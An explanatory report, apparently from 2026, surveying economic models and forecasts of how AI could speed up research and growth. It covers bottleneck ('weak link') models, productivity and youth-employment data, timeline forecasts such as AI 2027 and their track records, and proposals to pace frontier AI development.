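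They also doubt that AI will automate science before other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. An AI that could also handle tissue samples and equipment and work with colleagues could probably do most other jobs too. Since the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, most of the demand for such an AI would come from outside research.

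Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI used only for research would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their figures also suggest that using AI for research is more valuable than their conclusion implies. They estimate that a 1% rise in labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% rise in research. But research is so much smaller that the same number of extra copies would increase it by 20 times the percentage. The first extra copies would therefore raise output roughly four times as much if they did research as if they did other work, although the benefit would take longer to arrive.

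Most of that benefit would go to firms other than the one that paid for the research, which is one reason Erdil and Barnett expect companies to use AI mainly for ordinary work. Their argument is therefore more convincing about where AI companies will earn money than about where growth will come from. Trammell and Korinek (2023) take a position in between in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models. They conclude that automating research speeds up the transformation but may not produce it alone.

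Faster research could also become less ambitious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields but also helps competitors. A new product then earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it, so beyond some level of automation, firms prefer small, safe improvements to large, risky ones. Total progress can still rise because the small improvements come more often.

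### Weak links

Economists often call bottleneck tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The argument about AI goes back to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the paper found that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas, but that growth remains limited by whatever is hard to improve. Benjamin Jones later applied the idea to research tasks, and Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied it to the whole economy.

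For two tasks, the formula has the same form as in Benjamin Jones's model of research:

output = (a × X^θ + b × Z^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1)/σ

X and Z are the amounts of the two tasks, and a and b are their shares of spending at the start, when X and Z both equal 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is near 0, it hardly can. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of either task is enough for unlimited output.

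Suppose a building firm spends a fifth of its money on design and the rest on construction. With σ at 0.5, θ is −1 and the formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.2/design + 0.8/construction)

If design becomes free and unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/0.8, or 1.25 times its old level. The same builders put up 25% more houses, perhaps because better plans waste less of their time. With σ at 0.3, the gain is only 10%.

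Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this calculation to the US economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. Labour receives about two-thirds, so the authors treat the automation of half of all labour as a third of GDP:

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

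These gains look small partly because the calculation leaves the amount of all other work unchanged, but people whose jobs AI took over would look for other work. If all the workers and other resources that a third of GDP now pays for could move to the remaining two-thirds, each remaining task would get 50% more of them. At a σ of 0.3, output would then be about 79% higher instead of 19%. That is an upper limit, because a lawyer can't quickly become an electrician, but it shows that retraining could matter more than improving the AI.

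The history of computers is the best evidence that weak links limit growth. Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s (reported in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. In the private business sector, at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) up to 2023 would not have happened. They conclude that growth came mostly from giving more tasks to machines. The weakest part of the estimate is its data on automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year,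 a measurement they call "heroic".

### How long would the weak links last?

If AI keeps taking over tasks, the weak links disappear one by one. Jones and Tonetti simulate this with a model in which automation also speeds up research, and research speeds up automation. They run it once with machines improving at the pace typical of US business, and once with every machine improving as fast as computers have:

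| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

As with the runaway equation for AI research, something outside the model would stop growth before income became infinite.

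The eventual outcome depends on the last few tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks always need people and machines do the other 95% without limit, output rises about 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3 and 20-fold if it is 0.5. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

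In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but make its dangers arrive sooner. Growth needs nearly every link to improve, whereas an attacker who hacks the financial system has to break only one.

Optimists reply that past automation is a poor guide. A combine harvester took over one job on a farm, while an AI that met Amodei's definition could do anything a person does through a computer, so many weak links could be automated at once. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

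### When fields feed each other

Davidson and colleagues model an innovation network, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better chips run more AI workers, who find better algorithms and design still better chips. The AI workers also produce ordinary goods and services, and some of the income pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

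Whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in fields such as algorithms and chips, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI takes over from people. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists' own summary from the summer of 2026, finds that automating only 8% of tasks in every sector would double long-run growth, and automating 13% would make it explosive. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished more slowly.

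The step from 8% to 13% matters so much because feedback compounds. The formula for long-run growth in Jones and Tonetti's model shows the same effect:

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth and Φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.5 gives growth of 1%, 0.8 gives 4% and 0.95 gives 19%. If Φ is 1 or more, growth keeps accelerating.

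Jones and Tonetti's values for Φ are 0.95 in the business case and about 2 in the computing case. So even their slow scenario eventually leads to growth of 19% a year if the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking towards zero, though it takes well over a century to get near that rate. The two groups of economists therefore disagree more about how long the economy would take to reach its eventual growth rate than about how high that rate could be.

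The 13% threshold assumes a σ of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. History is a reason not to apply it directly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of all tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, yet growth didn't take off. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, and show that growth can explode despite them if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their six-year simulation, described earlier, leaves bottlenecks out. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth.

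Researchers could check much of this. Statistical agencies publish labour's share of income, and researchers can estimate the returns to research from past progress, though the wide ranges for AI software show how hard that is. The most useful new measurement would be an annual one, in the same sectors, of the share of tasks that AI completes without people. In a model with bottlenecks, how fast that share changes matters more than its level. Anthropic's 26% comes from AI research at a single company, which is much easier to automate than work on a building site or a hospital ward.

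### Two thresholds for AI companies

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, who work at Google DeepMind, ask why AI that matches people on many tests has changed the economy so little. They distinguish competence (skill at tasks such as coding or writing) from coordination (how well workers combine their efforts). Greater competence raises output per worker in a company of any size. Better coordination lets a company grow larger before adding workers makes it less productive.

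In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Working alone, each has a competence of only 1.8 because their weaker skill holds them back. A company with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at each task would outperform any of these people working alone, but not the mixed company. Copies of one model can't form such a team because they all have the same strengths and gaps.

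In the example, a company's most productive size is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c measures how well its members coordinate. At a c of 0.75, which the example gives to most people, the best size is six. It is 16 or 17 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above there is no limit, and a larger company always produces more per worker.

That produces the sudden change. As AI becomes more competent, wages and prices can shift gradually while companies stay about the same size or shrink. Once AI coordination passes the threshold, huge companies made up mostly of AI can undercut the rest, and people may lose jobs quickly. Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

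Who does the work could change suddenly without a sudden jump in growth. With c at 1.1, just past the threshold, a company that becomes a thousand times larger produces only about twice as much per worker. Today's agents also seem to be below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Newer agents coordinate better, but in Anthropic's proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, more than ten times as many agents wrote text only about three times as fast.

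### How quickly do people take up AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the economy will change slowly even if AI improves fast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and changing how organizations work. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity. Early factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors.

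User numbers have grown much faster than that comparison suggests. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from just over 800 million about a year earlier. The Next Web reported that the company's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier. But Fortune reported in December that annualized revenue, at about $50 billion, had hardly changed in two months. That revenue is roughly $42 a year per weekly user, and less than 0.05% of world output.

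Revenue growth understates the growth in AI work because prices fall so fast. If revenue tripled in a year while prices fell 13-fold, the annual rate described earlier, it would pay for almost 40 times as much work of the same standard, though customers spend much of the saving on better models instead. Weak links would produce the same pattern, with the amount of AI work growing rapidly while its share of the economy stays small.

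Change inside companies looks much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In the surveys of finance, 86% of UK financial firms use AI, but only 2% give agents broad autonomy. A company can buy access to a model in minutes, then spend years changing who approves decisions and who is liable for mistakes. The 2026 figures therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between using a tool and reorganizing work around it, but contradict a simple version of their view, in which everything about AI spreads slowly.

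Estimates of the gains from today's kind of AI also depend on how much work companies will find it profitable to automate. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and got 0.7 points a year. Both estimates predate capable agents, so they are weak evidence about what 2026 models could do.

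### What the productivity figures show

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, revised this to 4.9%, the highest rate in six years. An estimate that changes this much in about a month is too unreliable to show the effect of AI.

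Longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Before the revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put productivity growth for the latest year at 2.1%. Growth has clearly improved since the 2010s. Growing at 2.3% rather than 1.5% has added about 5% to output per hour since 2019. But that period began three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the gain. The current rate is also close to the average since 1947 and far below the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts.

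Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the latest year while the broader productivity measure rose. Manufacturing was already stagnant before 2019, so this difference isn't clear evidence that AI helps offices more than factories. Workers' share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation can lower that share, as can anything else that raises profits faster than pay.

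AI also raises output because companies are spending so much on it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses the AI that runs there. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman thinks the construction boom and rising share prices have clearly supported demand. Furman sees early evidence of a small productivity gain from AI, but considers it debatable.

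### What the job figures show

Young workers are the group most likely to show an early effect of AI, because companies often give them the routine tasks it does best. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, which found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs such as software engineering and customer service fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of experienced workers held steady. It also cites a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh that casts doubt on whether AI caused the decline.

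Three more recent studies don't settle the question:

- In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*.
- The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
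- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in November that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics.

The French and American results are compatible, because companies usually cut hiring before they dismiss anyone. If a company normally hires a tenth of its staff each year and cuts that by a fifth, new graduates notice at once, but its workforce shrinks by only 2% in the first year. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the other two, and suggests that something besides AI, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the fall in hiring.

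Erdil and Barnett predicted that waves of automation would displace large numbers of workers before AI made growth or scientific progress explosive. If they are right, total employment in exposed jobs should fall sharply well before growth reaches 10% a year. None of the three studies has found such a fall. But in Davidson and colleagues' model, automating a few fields such as software and chip research could speed up growth while most people still had their jobs.

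## When do forecasters expect this?

In the boldest current forecasts, AI becomes able to replace expert AI researchers in 2027 or 2028. Faster science and economic growth would come later, and the few forecast dates for them range from about 2030 to the second half of the century. Since 2024, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, while the heads of AI companies have usually predicted advances somewhat too early.

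Arguments about dates often confuse four events: a model becomes able to do expert work, many copies of it are in use, science speeds up, and the economy speeds up. A company may have the model well before many copies are in use, because it needs enough chips to run them and may keep the model to itself. Science visibly speeds up only after the copies' experiments produce results, and the economy only after firms use those results.

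The table lists the main forecasts by event. The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI.

| Event | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do expert work | Amodei: "powerful AI" | As early as 2027, possibly much later |
| | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |
| | AI Futures Project: AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027 |
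| | AI Futures Project: AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Many copies in use | Amodei's thought experiment: 50 million geniuses | About 2027 |
| Science visibly faster | Amodei: 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 2032 to 2038, if powerful AI arrives during 2027 |
| Economy visibly faster | Jones and Tonetti, fast scenario: growth above 6% a year | By 2030 |
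| | Jones and Tonetti, slow scenario: growth of 2.5% a year | 2075 |

### AI that can do expert work

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also "considerably further out". He pointed to METR's time horizons and the steady rise in AI's abilities, but gave no probability and said the exact timing deserved its own essay.

When OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September 2026, it said its target was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself decides what counts as an automated intern or researcher.

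*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but many readers took the story as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw a 50% chance, was already 2028. Another co-author suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

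The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, and 2029 and 2030 10% each, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its new median and reported a larger delay than there had been.

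The same article gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
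| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple way to date a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This is AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes those engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, thought the milestone needed 20, and assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months:

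log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The calculation gives May 2028. This date is sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. If the uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update responded to METR's study of Anthropic, which implies that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. All the authors now expect that a company will probably be able to do without human researchers sometime in 2027.

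Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from their full model, restricted to the simulations that match METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is limited evidence for them, because most of the methods use data about Anthropic, and METR's estimate is uncertain. The forecasters also couldn't determine why their August model had been so wrong, which is a reason to trust its successor less.

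Other groups give wider ranges. An Epoch AI article describes 421 people who took a forecasting survey for 2025. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Most had found the survey through a newsletter about AI or its posts on X, so they are a poor sample of experts in general. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that human-level AI may come "within the next decade or less". They warn that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties expand so quickly that a median date may be of little use for decisions.

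### Why researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

Part of the disagreement is about research itself. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was recognizing the good ones. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

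Company researchers and academics also work in different cultures. Company researchers have watched from inside their firms as several generations of models improved, and one said that past arguments for a slowdown "just turned out to be false". A professor described scepticism as part of academic life: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Another academic said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot.

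People on both sides have something to gain from their positions. AI companies need investors, and they tend to attract staff who already believe in rapid progress. Academics gain standing by finding faults in other people's claims. The AI Futures Project campaigns for slower development, and short timelines make its case more urgent. Field and colleagues did not choose their 25 participants at random, so the interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view.

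One company researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would double every four months and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, which implies a date of spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in September 2026, more than half a year earlier.

Higher benchmark scores won't resolve every disagreement. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think the tests leave out most of what a job requires. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

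### From one capable model to millions of copies

In Amodei's thought experiment, 50 million geniuses appear in about 2027, so the first two events happen at nearly the same time. Whether they would actually be that close depends partly on how the company uses its chips. Field and colleagues asked researchers what companies would do with models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One reasoned that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, so selling it to customers would be a waste. Others said that companies have to show investors growing revenue and can't hold back a product while rivals sell theirs.

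Falling costs make large numbers of AI copies likely in the longer run. Genewein and colleagues assume that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford an effort like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, even if the best models stopped improving.

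### Faster science and a faster economy

Amodei's 5 to 10 years for biology start only when powerful AI arrives, so if it arrives a year later, his dates in the table also move a year later.

AI has already visibly changed mathematics. Fields with slow experiments will take longer, and for that reason a doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected research milestones in biology and drug discovery to come later.

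Economists' dates are mostly conditional too. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches its singularity by the end of 2033 if AI has automated all software research and 5% of other work by the end of 2027. This date is at the early extreme because the simulation has no bottlenecks.

### How good were earlier forecasts?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which collects predictions from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

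The six predictions below cover AI ability, scientific results, code and jobs. Two come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent claims.

| Prediction | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026, about 28 years early |
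| AI does three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026, eight months early |
| AI scores 40% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2025 | Median of the 421 survey participants | 40.7%, on time |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Amodei | Late |
| AI agents "join the workforce" in 2025 | Altman | Late |
| No large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | Correct |

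The website lists four of its five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site is designed to collect the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate careful forecasters are. The two company predictions in the table also look less wrong with time. The large software rewrites of 2026 are roughly what Altman described, though they came about a year later than he predicted.

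Based on this record, Todd suggests a rule of thumb that events company leaders predict within six months will take 6 to 18 months. If longer forecasts could also take up to three times as long, Amodei's forecast of one to two years would cover January 2027 to January 2032, and OpenAI's automated researcher could arrive as late as March 2031. Eighteen months of results are weak evidence for adjusting forecasts that extend years ahead.

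Sceptics have been wrong too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's advances in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He thinks his forecast was too slow partly because he expected the faster progress since 2024 to fade. He also misread test scores. Benchmark scores follow a kind of curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

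AI's abilities have arrived sooner than forecast, at least for work that a computer can check. Whether its economic effects have arrived later than forecast depends on the measure. Revenue also came early. The 421 participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Even *AI 2027* was too low, forecasting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

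Growth and employment have changed about as little as most forecasters expected, though some company leaders had promised faster change.

*AI 2027* has held up quite well overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group's August estimate was 70% to 90%. The scenario's clearest misses were political. It had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found little sign of this. It also had the public becoming much more worried about AI, but the group found no sign of that in the survey it had chosen.

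### How policy could change the dates

The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. It was unclear about this until August, and some of its members had made less allowance for government action than its documents implied. Someone who forecasts 2027 on that assumption may still expect a later date, because governments or companies might slow development.

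In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control.

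This wait of two or three months would matter more as AI research sped up. If a new generation of AI takes six months to build, the wait makes each cycle a third to a half longer. If AI researchers cut the building time to one month, the same wait makes each cycle three to four times as long. However fast the research became, a company could complete at most four to six cycles a year. A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so the wait's effect would depend heavily on how "much stronger" is defined.

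The US government has already delayed some releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both cases. Such delays postpone the date when many customers can run copies of a model, but they may not slow AI research much, because a company can keep using an unreleased model internally.

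A much longer delay would probably need an agreement between countries. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which action by the United States and China postpones superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen. Even in that scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, because companies keep deploying existing AI.
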